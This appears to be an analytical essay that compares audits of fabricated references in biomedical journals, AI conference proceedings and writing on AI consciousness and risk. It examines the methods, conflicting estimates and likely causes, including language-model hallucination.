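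That figure describes papers that journals accepted. The 2,241 don't include preprints that an editor rejected because of their references and nobody else published. Journals may therefore stop many more than 14.7% of fabricated references. Joe Shockman, chief executive of the reference-checking company Grounded AI, told Naddaf and Quill that its software flags about ten times as many problems in submissions as in published papers. The company sells this software to publishers, and some of the difference may come from papers that editors rejected for other reasons. Still, Alison Johnston, who co-edits the *Review of International Political Economy*, reported rejecting a quarter of about 100 submissions in January 2026 because of false references. The 85.3% does show that once a paper is on its way to acceptance, reviewers and copy-editors seldom remove a false reference from it.

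A journal's standing is only a limited guide to how likely its references are to be fabricated. The team ranked the journals in PubMed Central by how often their papers become highly cited. The rate of fabricated references was clearly higher in the bottom tenth and clearly lower in the top tenth, but among the journals in between it ranged from 0.11% to 0.24% with no consistent trend.

### The *Lancet* audit

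Topaz told 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, an interview for a Chinese newspaper, that the project began after a chatbot added a fabricated reference to a commentary Topaz had asked it to polish. Topaz knew the risk and had checked every citation, but didn't catch the fabricated one until the journal's editor queried it before publication.

The team examined 2,471,758 papers that PubMed Central added between January 2023 and 18 February 2026. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) explains the procedure. For each reference with an identifier, software compared the details in the reference list with the official record for that identifier. Filters, including a language model, removed harmless discrepancies such as shortened titles. The software then searched for the remaining cited works in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar.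 A work that appeared in none of them counted as fabricated, and a real work with the wrong identifier counted as an ordinary error.

This produced 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. (Retraction Watch printed the first number as 4,406, apparently by swapping two digits.) The share of papers with at least one rose about tenfold:

| Period | Papers with at least one fabricated reference |
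|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 |
| 1 January to 18 February 2026 | 1 in 277 |

The team's headline figure, a "12-fold" rise, is based on the number of fabricated references rather than the number of papers containing them. There were about four fabricated references per 10,000 papers in 2023, 51.3 at the end of 2025 and 56.9 in early 2026.

Of the affected papers, 2,564 had one or two fabricated references and 246 had three or more. The worst case the team describes is a 2025 paper on a type of urinary surgery, in which 18 of the 30 references checked were fabricated. The fabricated references fitted the paper's narrow subject and named real urologists as authors.

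Review articles were 57% more likely than other papers to contain a fabricated reference (16.7 per 10,000 papers against 10.6). This is worrying because doctors and the writers of clinical guidelines rely on reviews, but it doesn't show that people take less care when writing them. As Topaz acknowledged in the interview, reviews have longer reference lists, which gives them more chances to include a false entry. If the average review cites more than about 1.6 times as many works as other papers, its rate per reference is no higher.

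Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026) reports that publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers at the time of the audit, which leaves about 45 with a correction, retraction or other notice. Many of the rest were very new, since around three-quarters of the affected papers had appeared since the start of 2025 if the archive grew at a steady pace. In many cases, nobody may have told the publisher about the problem. The figure is therefore better evidence that publishers weren't looking for fabricated references than that they refused to correct them.

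The team estimated that 91% of the references it counted as fabricated really were. Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, an organisation that produces systematic reviews of medical evidence, told Retraction Watch that this validation used 500 records and that the letter gives too little detail about the method. If references were wrongly flagged at a constant rate, these errors would make up over a third of the low 2023 count but only a few per cent of the 2026 count, so the true rise would be steeper than the reported one. More seriously, the team did not estimate recall, the share of all fabricated references that its method caught.

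### *Nature*'s sample

Naddaf and Quill report a third approach, used by journalists at *Nature*. With the company Grounded AI, they drew a random sample of more than 4,000 publications from 2025, including book chapters and conference papers, from five large publishers: Elsevier, Sage, Springer Nature, Taylor & Francis and Wiley. The company's software looked for the closest match to every reference and gave each publication a risk score. To judge which errors suggested AI use, the company had generated 20,000 artificial papers with two language models and recorded the models' mistakes.

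The journalists then checked the 100 most suspicious publications by hand. Of these, 65 cited at least one work that didn't seem to exist. In 22, the flagged references were real. The other 13 were unclear, in some cases because they cited regional journals in other languages.

In the sample, 65 of 4,000 publications, or about 1.6%, had invalid references. The article applies that rate to the roughly seven million scholarly publications of 2025 to get a rough estimate of more than 110,000 with invalid references. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 86,000 to 142,000. The sample also gave five publishers equal weight regardless of size and left out all others, so it doesn't represent the whole literature.

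The 1.6% is probably too low even for the sample, because the software had found some risk in a few hundred more publications, which the journalists didn't check. Kathryn Weber-Boer of Digital Science, a research data company, also pointed out that large publishers have more resources for checking references than small ones.

### Why the estimates for one archive differ

The headline figures from the two large audits are similar but not directly comparable. One audit found fabricated references in one paper in 277, or 0.36% of papers. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 0.27% of references in PubMed Central are fabricated, and a typical paper there has about 50 references.

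The *Lancet* audit checked 97.1 million references in 2.47 million papers, or about 39 per paper. In early 2026 it found 56.9 fabricated references per 10,000 papers, which is about 0.014% of references. The estimate of 0.27% is 19 times as high, even though it describes August 2025, when fabricated references were less common.

| Estimate | Share of papers affected | Share of references fabricated |
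|---|---|---|
| *Lancet* audit | 0.22% in 2025, 0.36% in early 2026 | about 0.014% in early 2026 |
| Zhao and colleagues, PubMed Central | rise of at least 1.4 points | 0.27% in August 2025 |
| Naddaf and Quill, five publishers | at least 1.6% in 2025 | not measured |

The most likely explanation is that the *Lancet* audit checked only some of the references. HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* reports that the audit kept only references with a PubMed ID and excluded the other 23%. An invented work has no PubMed ID, so the audit could detect one only if its reference carried another article's ID.

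How often that happens depends on who adds the IDs. A reader commenting under Retraction Watch's report argues that publishers or PubMed Central add most of them with matching software, because few journals ask authors for them. If so, the software would give IDs to most real biomedical references but not to most invented ones, and the audit would have discarded most fabricated references before it began. I think the argument is good, though it is not a measurement, and it requires only a modest rate of fabrication among references without IDs. If 0.014% of references with IDs were fabricated, a rate of about 1.1% among those without IDs would bring the overall rate to 0.27%.

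The gap may also arise because the *Lancet* team counted individual cases after strict filtering, whereas Zhao and colleagues estimated an excess. Strict filtering can shrink a count greatly, and Denny and colleagues confirmed only 30 of their 464 suspicious references. But most of the references they discarded had ordinary errors of the kind that Zhao and colleagues subtract through the baseline. False alarms could explain the whole gap only if about 95% of the excess in PubMed Central referred to real works, and in that case the students' manual check would have found far fewer invented ones.

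*Nature*'s analysis helps distinguish between these explanations, because it confirmed cases by hand without requiring a PubMed ID. Its rate for 2025 was about seven times the *Lancet* audit's. The samples differ, since *Nature*'s covered all subjects, but the result suggests that careful confirmation doesn't by itself produce a very low rate.

The *Lancet* team's filters may still have removed some fabricated references. If they removed half of them, the corrected rate would be about 0.03%, only a ninth of the other estimate. The filters would need to have removed about 95% of them to explain the whole gap on their own.

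Differences in title matching probably matter less. Zhao and colleagues count a real work as non-existent if its title is badly distorted, while the *Lancet* team's language model may have classified some such titles as informal abbreviations. This would raise Zhao and colleagues' estimate and lower the *Lancet* team's. However, Zhao and colleagues found a similar rise when they let titles differ by 50% more, so the exact threshold can't explain a nineteenfold difference.

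The gap is also narrower when measured by paper. The rise of at least 1.4 points in PubMed Central is about six times the *Lancet* audit's figure for 2025, not 19 times. This would make sense if affected papers often have several fabricated references but only one or two with an ID.

The *Lancet* figure is therefore best treated as a minimum, and the true rate in PubMed Central in mid-2025 was probably much closer to 0.27%. Counting how many of the unmatched references that Zhao and colleagues found there have PubMed IDs would test this directly, but neither team seems to have published that number. Neither audit covers fabricated references that keep a real title and change only the authors, or real works cited for claims they don't support.

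### How much of the rise comes from language models

In all four collections, fabricated references rose most steeply from mid-2024. The *Lancet* audit found the same pattern in PubMed Central, after little change in 2023. The timing suggests that language models are responsible, but it doesn't explain why the steepest rise began about 18 months after ChatGPT's release.

The *Lancet* team attributes the delay to publication time. Biomedical papers take 100 to 200 days from submission to publication, so papers written with chatbots would start to appear in the archive months after the chatbots were released. That accounts for only about half a year of the year-and-a-half delay. It also can't explain why arXiv and bioRxiv, which post papers within days, followed a similar pattern. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the later rise reflects new AI search and research tools that supply citations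 automatically. This fits the dates better, although the best of those tools invent few references. Researchers may simply have taken a while to move from asking chatbots to polish sentences to asking them for sources.

Zhao and colleagues also compared fabricated references with signs of AI writing. They ran the detector Pangram on a tenth of arXiv abstracts, averaged the scores within each subfield, and subtracted the subfield's average from before ChatGPT. Subfields with more AI-style writing had higher excess rates, with a correlation of 0.441, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. A different method of estimating AI use, applied to all the abstracts, gave a correlation of 0.363. Individual papers with stronger signs of AI writing also had more fabricated references.

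A correlation of 0.441 means that AI-style writing accounts for about 19% of the variation between subfields. The true relationship could be stronger, because detector errors weaken any correlation and an abstract gives little evidence of how the authors compiled their references. The relationship could also be partly indirect. Subfields with many inexperienced authors may have both more AI writing and more careless citation, even if neither causes the other.

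Paper mills, businesses that sell ready-made manuscripts or places on author lists, are the main rival explanation. The *Lancet* team found 11 papers published in one surgical journal in 2025 that shared the same two core authors and contained 15 fabricated references in total. Their subjects were as different as gene-editing diagnostics and gut bacteria. Topaz told Retraction Watch that the problem was concentrated in large open-access journals and publishers, where others have found more paper-mill activity. One unnamed publisher's rate of fabricated references was more than 14 times that of the most selective journals.

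Paper mills can't easily account for the rest of the pattern. Their customers mainly want journal publications, so mills have less reason to post papers on arXiv and SSRN, where the excess rates are higher than in PubMed Central. Mills probably also use language models, in which case a fabricated reference from a mill is still a product of AI.

The rise is probably not just a result of changes in what the archives include, although such changes could raise an archive's average rate of fabricated references even if no journal got worse. PubMed Central began to take in preprints during this period, but Zhao and colleagues still found the rise after removing preprints from their PubMed Central sample. It is also unlikely that four separately run collections changed in the same way at the same time. Cursor's *Growing number of phantom citations in scientific articles* (2026) reports that the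 share of articles by scientists in the Netherlands that cite non-existent works has increased sevenfold since ChatGPT's arrival, so the rise is not confined to countries where paper mills are known to be common.

Some more direct evidence also points to language models. Nick Morley, a co-founder of Grounded AI, told Naddaf and Quill that the faults his team found in 2025 publications differ in kind from those it saw before language models spread. Chatbots produced both Cabanac's phantom *Nature* paper and the false entry in Topaz's own commentary, according to the people who used them. Given this evidence, the timing, and the spread across unrelated collections, language models probably caused most of the increase, though any particular entry could have another origin.

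## Auditing the papers of AI research itself

AI researchers publish much of their most influential work at conferences, but the large audits of archives did not report on conference papers separately. Since late 2025, several teams have audited conference proceedings directly. Two of these audits seem to conflict on NeurIPS 2025. One found a fabricated reference in about 1% of papers, while the other found at least two in about 5%.

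### GPTZero's hundred cases

The lower figure comes from the company GPTZero, which scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025 (Shmatko, Adam and colleagues, *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*). Its software flagged references it couldn't find online, and its staff checked these by hand. They published 100 that they judged fabricated, each with a note on what was wrong. One entry credits WebVoyager, a real 2024 paper on AI agents that browse the web, to "John Doe and Jane Smith" and gives it another paper's arXiv number.

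The company puts the number of affected papers at 51 in one place and 53 in another. Its table lists 51 different titles, or 1.05% of the papers scanned. Four of them account for 28 of the references, including 13 in a paper on measuring how uncertain language models are. Another 25 papers have two each, and 22 have one.

This 1% is a minimum. Shmatko and colleagues write that they found hundreds of such references, so the round figure of 100 is probably the number they chose to publish.

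They call these entries "vibe citations", meaning references that probably came from generative AI. This definition depends on a cause that the entry doesn't reveal. For example, the company treats dropped co-authors as a sign of AI, yet its own example of an ordinary human error also has a missing author. A few of the 100 could easily be human mistakes. One lists DeepFM, a method for predicting clicks on adverts, with the authors, year and conference of the paper on Adam, a standard optimiser for training neural networks. A single bad paste in a bibliography file would produce that. Another cites a 2024 "preprint" by four real collaborators, which may be a manuscript they never posted. A third has the right first author but the wrong title, co-authors and arXiv number, and the citing authors told the company which 2021 paper they had meant.

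GPTZero also ran its AI-text detector on the affected papers. It labeled two as likely AI-generated and 20 as a mixture of human and AI writing. The other 29, including the one with 13 false references, have neither label. A conference that checked for fabricated references only in papers with either label would have missed more than half of the affected papers.

The company had earlier tried its reference checker on papers still under review. In *GPTZero finds over 50 new hallucinations in ICLR 2026 submissions*, Esau, Shmatko and colleagues report scanning 300 submissions to ICLR, another leading AI conference. Three to five reviewers had missed each fabricated reference, and according to Ansari some of the affected submissions had average ratings of 8 out of 10. BetaKit's *Startup investigation reveals 50 peer-reviewed papers contained AI-hallucinated citations* puts the number of affected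 papers at 50, which would be one in six of those scanned. That rate would apply to the whole conference only if the 300 were a random sample. It also isn't a rate for published papers, because ICLR later rejected every submission with a confirmed fabricated reference.

### How common bad references were before chatbots

Xu and colleagues covered a longer period, which provides a baseline from before chatbots. They collected 56,381 papers published from 2020 to 2025 at four AI conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, AAAI and IJCAI) and four computer security conferences. Their software looked up 2.2 million references by title and flagged 2,530 whose best match was too weak. Sixteen research assistants then spent about a month checking the flagged references. Of these, 1,301 were to real papers and 490 were to websites, code or other non-academic sources. The remaining 739, spread over 604 papers, were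 invalid. Among the invalid references, 603 were untraceable and 136 referred to a real work but had serious errors in the details.

Between 2020 and 2024, the share of papers with an invalid reference stayed between 0.76% and 0.98%. In 2025 it rose to 1.61%. The overall figure of 1.07% for the whole period therefore mostly reflects a background rate of bad references that predates ChatGPT. A 2022 security paper, for example, cites "Heimdallr: Scalable enclaves for modular applications" from the proceedings of a 2021 conference, which contain no such paper. Sixteen papers cite AugMix, a method for making image classifiers more robust, under a title that is half wrong. Xu and colleagues traced that error to the "cite" button on OpenReview, the website where many AI conferences run peer review.

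Assuming the rate would otherwise have stayed at its earlier average of 0.89%, whatever changed in 2025 added about 0.7 percentage points. All of the increase came from the AI conferences, where the number of affected papers roughly doubled, from 108 in 2024 to 225 in 2025. The number at the security conferences fell from 12 to 10.

These counts are probably too low. The software compared only titles, so it would have accepted the WebVoyager entry by "John Doe and Jane Smith". To see what it had missed, Xu and colleagues checked 400 of the references it accepted and found no invalid ones, which they took as a sign of high recall. But the sample was too small to show that, because invalid references made up 0.03% of the total. Even if the software had missed four times as many as it caught, a sample of 400 would more likely than not contain none.

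### Language processing and computing education

Sakai and colleagues examined all 17,842 papers that ACL, EMNLP and a sister conference, NAACL, published in 2024 and 2025, including workshop papers. They focused on references that mentioned arXiv or one of the ACL conferences, because good records of those works exist. Software found 2,950 papers with at least one reference it couldn't match, and the team confirmed by hand that 295 of them contained a fabricated reference.

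Only 20 of the 295 affected papers came from 2024, 0.28% of that year's papers. In 2025 the rate was 2.59%, rising over the year from 1.8% at NAACL to 1.9% at ACL and 3.7% at EMNLP. The problem also spread to the more selective parts of the programme. About half of the affected papers at NAACL and ACL in 2025 were in workshops, but at EMNLP more than two-thirds were in the main conference or in Findings, its companion volume.

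The number of unmatched references in a paper helped predict whether any were fabricated. Only 5% of papers with one unmatched reference had a fabricated one, compared with 77% of those with four or more. An editor with little time should start with papers that have four or more, although these make up only a fifth of the papers with fabricated references.

Sakai and colleagues also compared research areas at EMNLP 2025. Work on the safety and alignment of language models, on AI agents, and on making models more efficient had some of the higher shares of affected papers. All three areas were new that year, and the team suggests that new topics have too few qualified reviewers. Researchers in fast-moving areas also cite more recent papers, which are poorly covered in models' training data, so the pattern could arise even with good reviewers. The comparison is weak evidence that AI safety research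 has a worse problem than other areas, because it divides 105 affected papers among all of the conference's areas and a few papers could change the ranking.

Denny and colleagues searched 113,588 references in 5,225 papers from a neighbouring field, computing education, published between 2021 and April 2026. They confirmed 30 fabricated references, all in 14 papers from 2025 and 2026. At one conference, the SIGCSE Technical Symposium, the count rose from 3 references in 2025 to 17 in 2026, but the number of affected papers rose only from three to seven (2.3% of the 2026 papers), which could be chance. The absence of any confirmed case from 2021 to 2024 is better evidence of a real increase. The search concentrated on references to ACM publications and computing education venues, so it would have missed most fabricated references to other journals.

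### Why one conference has two rates

The higher figure for NeurIPS comes from Russinovich and colleagues, who ran RefChecker on the final versions of papers accepted at ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS and USENIX Security. They counted a reference as a likely hallucination if the work didn't exist or its author list was substantially wrong, and ignored errors in the year or venue. About one in twenty NeurIPS papers from 2025 had at least two likely hallucinations. The team also found some in award-winning papers.

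| Audit | Papers | How cases were decided | Share of papers affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shmatko and colleagues | NeurIPS 2025 | By hand | 1.1% |
| Russinovich and colleagues | NeurIPS 2025 | By software, with a web search for doubtful cases | About 5% with at least two |
| Xu and colleagues | Eight AI and security conferences, 2025 | By hand, after a title search | 1.6% |
| Sakai and colleagues | EMNLP 2025 | By hand | 3.7% |
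| Denny and colleagues | SIGCSE Technical Symposium 2026 | By hand | 2.3% |

The two NeurIPS audits count different things, so the gap between them is wider than it looks. GPTZero's table lists 29 papers with two or more fabricated references, or 0.6% of the papers it scanned. The other audit's rate is about eight times as high.

GPTZero's rate of about 1% could be much too low because it published only 100 of the "hundreds" of cases it found. If it found 300, spread across papers in the same way, the rate would be about 3%. GPTZero also left out 8% of the accepted papers, but this hardly affects the rate.

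**Author lists.** Software that looks for a cited work online will often accept a real title with false authors, but RefChecker compares the names. In computing education, 17 of the 30 fabricated references had a real title, so an audit that checked only titles would have missed those 17.

USENIX Security allows a more direct comparison, because Russinovich and colleagues report the same rate there as at NeurIPS, about one paper in twenty. The conference published 1,915 papers over six years, so this rate implies about 16 affected papers in an average year. Xu and colleagues, who compared titles, found ten affected papers in 2025 at all four security conferences combined. Most of the cases RefChecker flagged at USENIX therefore probably have a real title and the wrong authors, unless they are false alarms.

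**Human confirmation.** People who check flags by hand usually reject most of them. They upheld 29% of the references that Xu and colleagues' software flagged and 6% of the candidates in computing education. RefChecker instead settles doubtful cases with a further web search, so more false alarms may survive. A rough calculation shows how much they could matter. Suppose false flags fall on references at random and *m* is the average number per paper. The share of papers with at least two is then:

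1 − e⁻ᵐ(1 + m)

Papers in Xu and colleagues' collection cite 39 works on average. If RefChecker wrongly flagged 0.3% of real references, *m* would be 0.117 and only 0.6% of papers would have two or more false flags. At 0.9%, the share would be 4.9%, which would account for the entire reported figure. But Russinovich and colleagues found that likely hallucinations usually make up less than 1% of all references, so a 0.9% error rate would mean that nearly all of them were false alarms. That is hard to reconcile with the increase in likely hallucinations they found at several conferences after ChatGPT's release, since a constant rate of false alarms would have affected earlier papers too.

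GPTZero sells reference checking, and its article promotes the product to authors, reviewers and editors. After the ICLR scan, the company's chief technology officer, Alex Cui, told BetaKit, "We just struck gold but kind of in the wrong way." GPTZero's co-founder Edward Tian told Fortune (2026) that ICLR then hired the company to check future submissions. The company therefore has a reason to choose a prestigious conference and a memorable number. It has less reason to inflate the list, because anyone can look up the 100 entries and a wrong accusation would embarrass a company that sells reference checking. RefChecker is free and open source, although its developers also benefit from showing that it finds problems.

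The 1% estimate is almost certainly too low for NeurIPS. Authors submitted papers to NeurIPS and EMNLP at about the same time in 2025, and Sakai and colleagues confirmed a rate of 3.7% at EMNLP even though they checked only some of the references. The estimates for arXiv in *LLM hallucinations in the wild* also imply a rise of more than three percentage points. The best guess seems to be that a few per cent of NeurIPS papers have at least one fabricated reference. The claim that 5% have two or more could well be true if references with false author lists count as fabricated, but confirming it would require a hand-checked sample.

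### How 17% became 0.14%

İlter's audit of surveys about language models shows the risk of leaving flagged citations unchecked. The first version, from January 2026, extracted 5,514 citations from the PDFs of 50 arXiv surveys. It classed 939 of them, or 17.0%, as "phantoms" that led to no digital object. The paper described this rate as a stable "equilibrium of decay" and projected how the errors would build up as later surveys copied earlier ones.

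A reader, Rafał Wrona, then asked how the 17.0% fitted with the paper's own breakdown of the failures. The January version had classed only 5.1% of the phantoms as pure hallucinations and 16.4% as hallucinated identifiers. The other 78.5% were "parsing failures", which means there was trouble reading the entry, not that the work was missing.

İlter re-examined the data and published a replacement in November 2026, which identifies four errors:

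1. The pattern that extracted DOIs didn't stop where the DOI ended. If the PDF had lost a space, the program took the next words as part of the code and then reported that the code didn't work. Of 154 supposedly broken links, 116 had extra text attached and 33 were cut short.
2. The program extracted no citations at all from 16 of the 50 surveys. Those surveys held a third of the references, including nine of the 13 that turned out to be fabricated.
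3. The figures for individual papers, such as a maximum of 58.8%, don't follow from the archived data. The 16 unread surveys also entered the stored rates as zeros, as if their references were perfect.
4. The paper gave the study period as 16 months, but the surveys spanned only four and a half. The claim of a stable equilibrium rested on a flat trend over that period.

Only the first error directly turned real works into phantom references, and it accounts for at most a sixth of them. Much of the rest arose because PDF extraction had run the words of titles together and the program had treated pieces of tables and captions as references.

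İlter traced all 939 phantoms from the January audit back to the surveys' source files. The new audit automatically confirmed 652 as real works. Another 208 did not correspond to any reference. The remaining 79 included grey literature and real works with small errors, and none was fabricated. All 939 were therefore false positives, and the January audit had missed all 13 fabricated references.

The new audit read 9,281 references from the source files and confirmed 93% automatically. A second search covered the 326 that had only a partial match, no match or an identifier belonging to another work. İlter then reviewed all 326, with these results:

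| Verdict | References |
|---|---|
| Real work, found as cited or under a later title | 189 |
| Grey literature | 79 |
| Real work missing from the indexes | 19 |
| Real work whose entry the software had damaged | 18 |
| Chimeric reference | 9 |
| Probably fabricated, with no trace of the work | 4 |
| Real work with an altered title or author name | 4 |
| Unresolved | 4 |

The 13 fabricated references are 0.14% of the 9,012 that İlter could check, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.08% to 0.25%. That interval is too narrow because it assumes the references are independent, when seven of the 13 were in the code-switching survey and four were in another. Without those two surveys, the rate would have been about 0.02%. A different sample of 50 could easily have included no surveys like them, or several.

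In the same data, the rate is much higher when counted by paper instead of by reference. Four of the 50 surveys (8%) had at least one fabricated reference, though with so few surveys the true share could be anywhere from about 3% to 19%. Surveys cited 186 works each on average, so each had many more chances than a conference paper to include a fabricated one, and the higher rate doesn't mean that any given reference in a survey is more likely to be fabricated.

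The new figure also has weaknesses. İlter searched individually for only 46 of the 326 doubtful references and judged the other 280 from the closest record, the entry and general knowledge of the literature. Anthropic's Claude helped to prepare the verdicts, and no second person checked them independently. These problems are small compared with the original error. Even if all four unresolved references were fabricated, the rate would rise only to 0.19%. Readers should treat the 17% figure as withdrawn.

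The other audits based on PDFs could also overcount fabricated references. Sakai and colleagues would have reported that 17% of the papers at the conferences they studied had a fabricated reference, but checking by hand reduced the figure to 1.7%.

### Why reviewers missed them

Ansari sorted GPTZero's 100 NeurIPS cases into five categories:

| Category | References | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Total fabrication | 66 | A journal article on avatars by "John Smith and Jane Doe" |
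| Partial attribute corruption | 27 | MuSR, a real paper, with one author added, two missing and the wrong conference |
| Identifier hijacking | 4 | An arXiv number that leads to a paper with another title and other authors |
| Placeholder hallucination | 2 | A driving benchmark by "Firstname Lastname" |
| Semantic hallucination | 1 | A plausible but untraceable paper on interpretability by "Nanda, N." |

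Ansari argues that fabricated references get through because each one passes several quick tests, such as having a title that suits the subject, a link that opens a real paper, or a name the reviewer recognises. The main evidence is that all 100 references had a second type of fault. For example, a false article might also have a working identifier that belongs to something else. However, Ansari's coding procedure gave every reference both a primary and a secondary category, so the method guaranteed the 100% result.

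Most reviewers don't check reference lists, which is a simpler explanation than layered plausibility and fits better. Six of the 100 references contain unfilled placeholders that anyone could spot without looking anything up. One has an author called "AnotherAuthor Zhang", and three have arXiv numbers ending in "XXXX". In Xu and colleagues' survey, 23 of 30 reviewers said they did not check references thoroughly, and 24 said they had never suspected a fake one. The sample is small, but reviewers had little reason to exaggerate their own neglect.

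Reviewers also have less time for each paper. Submissions to NeurIPS rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025. That is an increase of 128%, not the more than 220% that Shmatko and colleagues report, but it is still a heavy burden for volunteers.

Peer review may indirectly filter out some papers with bad reference lists. Sakai and colleagues examined ACL conference submissions whose authors had agreed to make them public. In the February 2025 round, which fed into ACL 2025, 30% of these submissions had at least one reference that software couldn't match, compared with 18% of the papers that ACL published. However, only about a sixth of authors in that round had made their submissions public, and reviewers may have rejected the worst papers for other reasons.

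Ansari also suggests that models sometimes learn a false reference from one paper and repeat it in another. The example is an invented computer vision paper, "Neuralrgb-d", cited in a NeurIPS paper about a method called NFL-BA. Ansari found the same entry in a December 2024 preprint and inferred that a model had picked it up in training. But the preprint is also about NFL-BA, so it is almost certainly an earlier draft of the same paper, and the entry probably carried over from the draft's bibliography.

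### What the rates mean for AI results

None of these audits tested whether the affected papers' results were correct. The high ratings at ICLR and the awards that Russinovich and colleagues mention show that reviewers can admire a paper without checking its references, but not that repeating its experiments would give the same results.

How much a false reference matters depends on how the paper uses it. One of the NeurIPS papers proves mathematical limits on learning from "heavy-tailed" rewards, where extreme values are fairly common. Its two fabricated references concern delays in computer networks and responses to online adverts. Judging by their titles, they illustrate where such data occur, and the proofs don't depend on them. Another paper, on perceived bias in selection, cites a non-existent article by the economist Claudia Goldin on the gender wage gap. If the paper bases an assumption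 about how people behave on that article, the assumption needs another source. The paper with 13 false references is a worse case. Many of them describe earlier methods in its own area, so a reader can't rely on the list to judge what is new in the paper.

Ansari rejects the defence that a bad reference is harmless when the core mathematics is sound, because later researchers build on citations as well as theorems. This is a fair point about the literature as a whole and a good reason for conferences to correct such entries, but it doesn't show that any particular theorem is false.

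A fabricated reference is some evidence that a paper's authors were careless. *Machine learning research is not serious research* (2026), a sarcastically titled blog post, criticises NeurIPS for failing to signal that it won't tolerate such references in future. One commenter points out that putting a title into Google Scholar "is not a big ask". Authors who skip such an easy check may have skipped harder ones. The other faults in the reference lists of İlter's two worst surveys also suggest carelessness, though two surveys are weak evidence. A reader who finds a fabricated reference should look for signs of care elsewhere in the work, such as working code and baselines that match the published figures.

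Even at the higher estimates, the great majority of AI papers have no detectable fabricated references, so these rates don't justify dismissing the field's results. But a clean reference list is weak evidence that a paper was written carefully. RefChecker can scan a paper for about four cents, and as more authors run such tools before submitting, careless papers will have clean lists too.

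## Judging the writing on AI consciousness and AI risk

Nobody appears to have published an audit of the references in writing on AI consciousness (whether AI systems could have experiences, and what people would owe them if they did) or AI risk (how AI could cause serious harm, and how to prevent it). Both literatures include philosophy journal articles, preprints, books, think-tank reports and online forum posts, and the large audits covered only some of these. The rate of fabricated references in either literature is therefore unknown.

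Low perceived stakes may be one reason for the gap. The philosophy blog post *Frequency of fabricated references (probably AI generated) in biomedical papers* (Leiter Reports, 2026) contrasts fake citations in philosophy, which "won't get people killed", with those in medicine, which might. The contrast is fair for most philosophy but less convincing for AI risk, where governments use the literature and fabricated references have already turned up in South Africa's draft AI policy.

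### Cases found by chance

The nearest thing to a direct case is in *I Think, Therefore I Hallucinate* (2025), a preprint on error in minds and machines. Its fourth reference is to "A survey on artificial hallucinations in large language models" by Ji and others, with the arXiv number 2302.00000. No paper can have that number, because arXiv starts each month's numbering at 00001. The entry is probably a garbled reference to Ji and colleagues' well-known 2023 survey, "Survey of hallucination in natural language generation". Denny and colleagues might count it as fabricated and İlter as altered metadata, but one entry in one preprint isn't enough to estimate a rate.

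Writing on AI ethics has worse examples. The Times' *Publisher under fire after ‘fake’ citations found in AI ethics guide* (2025) concerns a Springer Nature book, *Social, Ethical and Legal Aspects of Generative AI*. Guillaume Cabanac, the computer scientist who had found a phantom paper under his own name, could not match at least 11 of the 21 references in one chapter to known works, or 8 of the 11 in another. One reference cites the "Harvard AI Journal", which does not exist. Nathan Camp of New Mexico State University reviewed the book separately and found invented references too, but six other chapters seemed accurate. Each chapter has different authors, so the two bad chapters are poor evidence about the other six.

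Other cases involve people who work on honesty or deception. Retraction Watch (2025) reports that a reader named Moore checked all 29 references in a *Journal of Academic Ethics* paper and judged at least 19 fabricated. The Prindle Institute (2026) discusses a dispute in which the journal *Bioethics* criticised the *Journal of Medical Ethics* over invented references. According to The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, an expert on AI misinformation gave a US court a declaration that cited a non-existent study of deepfakes.

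These cases show that knowing about AI's failings doesn't reliably protect an author from them. A false reference is more newsworthy in a book on AI ethics than in one on soil chemistry, so the cases don't show that writers on AI are worse than others. A reference audit would also miss some of the damage, because an author can attach an invented quotation to a real source. The New York Times' *Book on Truth in the Age of AI Contains Quotes Made Up* reports that Steven Rosenbaum's *The Future of Truth* contained more than half a dozen false or misattributed quotations in the sections the newspaper reviewed.

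### How far rates from other fields carry over

Several findings suggest that the rate is higher here than in, say, established biomedical journals. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* found a far higher excess rate on SSRN than on arXiv, and a higher one among authors with few earlier papers and those writing alone or in small teams. Philosophers usually write alone, and AI risk attracts many newcomers. Both subjects also involve recent work, which language models cite badly. Sakai and colleagues found that safety and alignment was one of the worse-affected areas at a 2025 language processing conference, though this finding is based on very few papers.

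None of this measures the rate of fabricated references in writing on AI consciousness and AI risk. SSRN's figure is an average across many fields, including law, economics and the humanities. If writing on AI risk supplied 2% of the references there, its own rate could be anywhere from zero to 5% and SSRN's overall rate would vary by only a tenth of a percentage point. Readers also can't take SSRN's rate and raise it because an author works alone, since it already includes the server's many single authors.

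The rate might also be lower, because people who study language models know that these models invent references and may check more carefully than a surgeon or an economist would. The cases above show that some don't, but nobody has measured how common this is. In August, infoDOCKET (2025) relayed a *Nature* report in which preprint services said that relatively few of their submissions showed signs of being machine-generated.

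A rough starting range for the share of fabricated references in preprints and reports is from İlter's 0.14%, for surveys about language models, to SSRN's 1.91%. The top is about 14 times the bottom, so the rate is very uncertain. Even at the top, about 49 references in 50 would lead to a real work. The range is therefore no reason to dismiss the literature on AI consciousness or AI risk, but it is little help in judging a particular paper. To judge one, a reader should open the sources its argument depends on. In a paper on AI consciousness, those are often the works to which the author attributes a theory or an objection. In a paper on AI risk, they may be the sources of a forecast, a survey result or a description of an incident.

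### SocArXiv's pause

In November 2025, SocArXiv, a free preprint server for the social sciences, announced a 90-day pause on accepting papers about AI models, including papers that tested or proposed them, and theories about the future of AI. It made exceptions for papers that peer-reviewed journals had accepted. Moderators decided case by case whether to accept empirical research on AI in society, such as a study of how AI affects workers.

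SocArXiv was receiving record numbers of submissions, many of them poor papers written by machine. Its director, Philip N. Cohen, says the pause was meant to relieve the moderators, encourage people to post AI papers elsewhere, and give the team time to write a policy. He does not list fabricated references among the reasons or say how many there were. The pause is decent evidence that the AI papers submitted to SocArXiv were bad enough, on average, for its volunteers to stop sorting them one by one. It is much weaker evidence about the papers that journals publish or that researchers in the field read.

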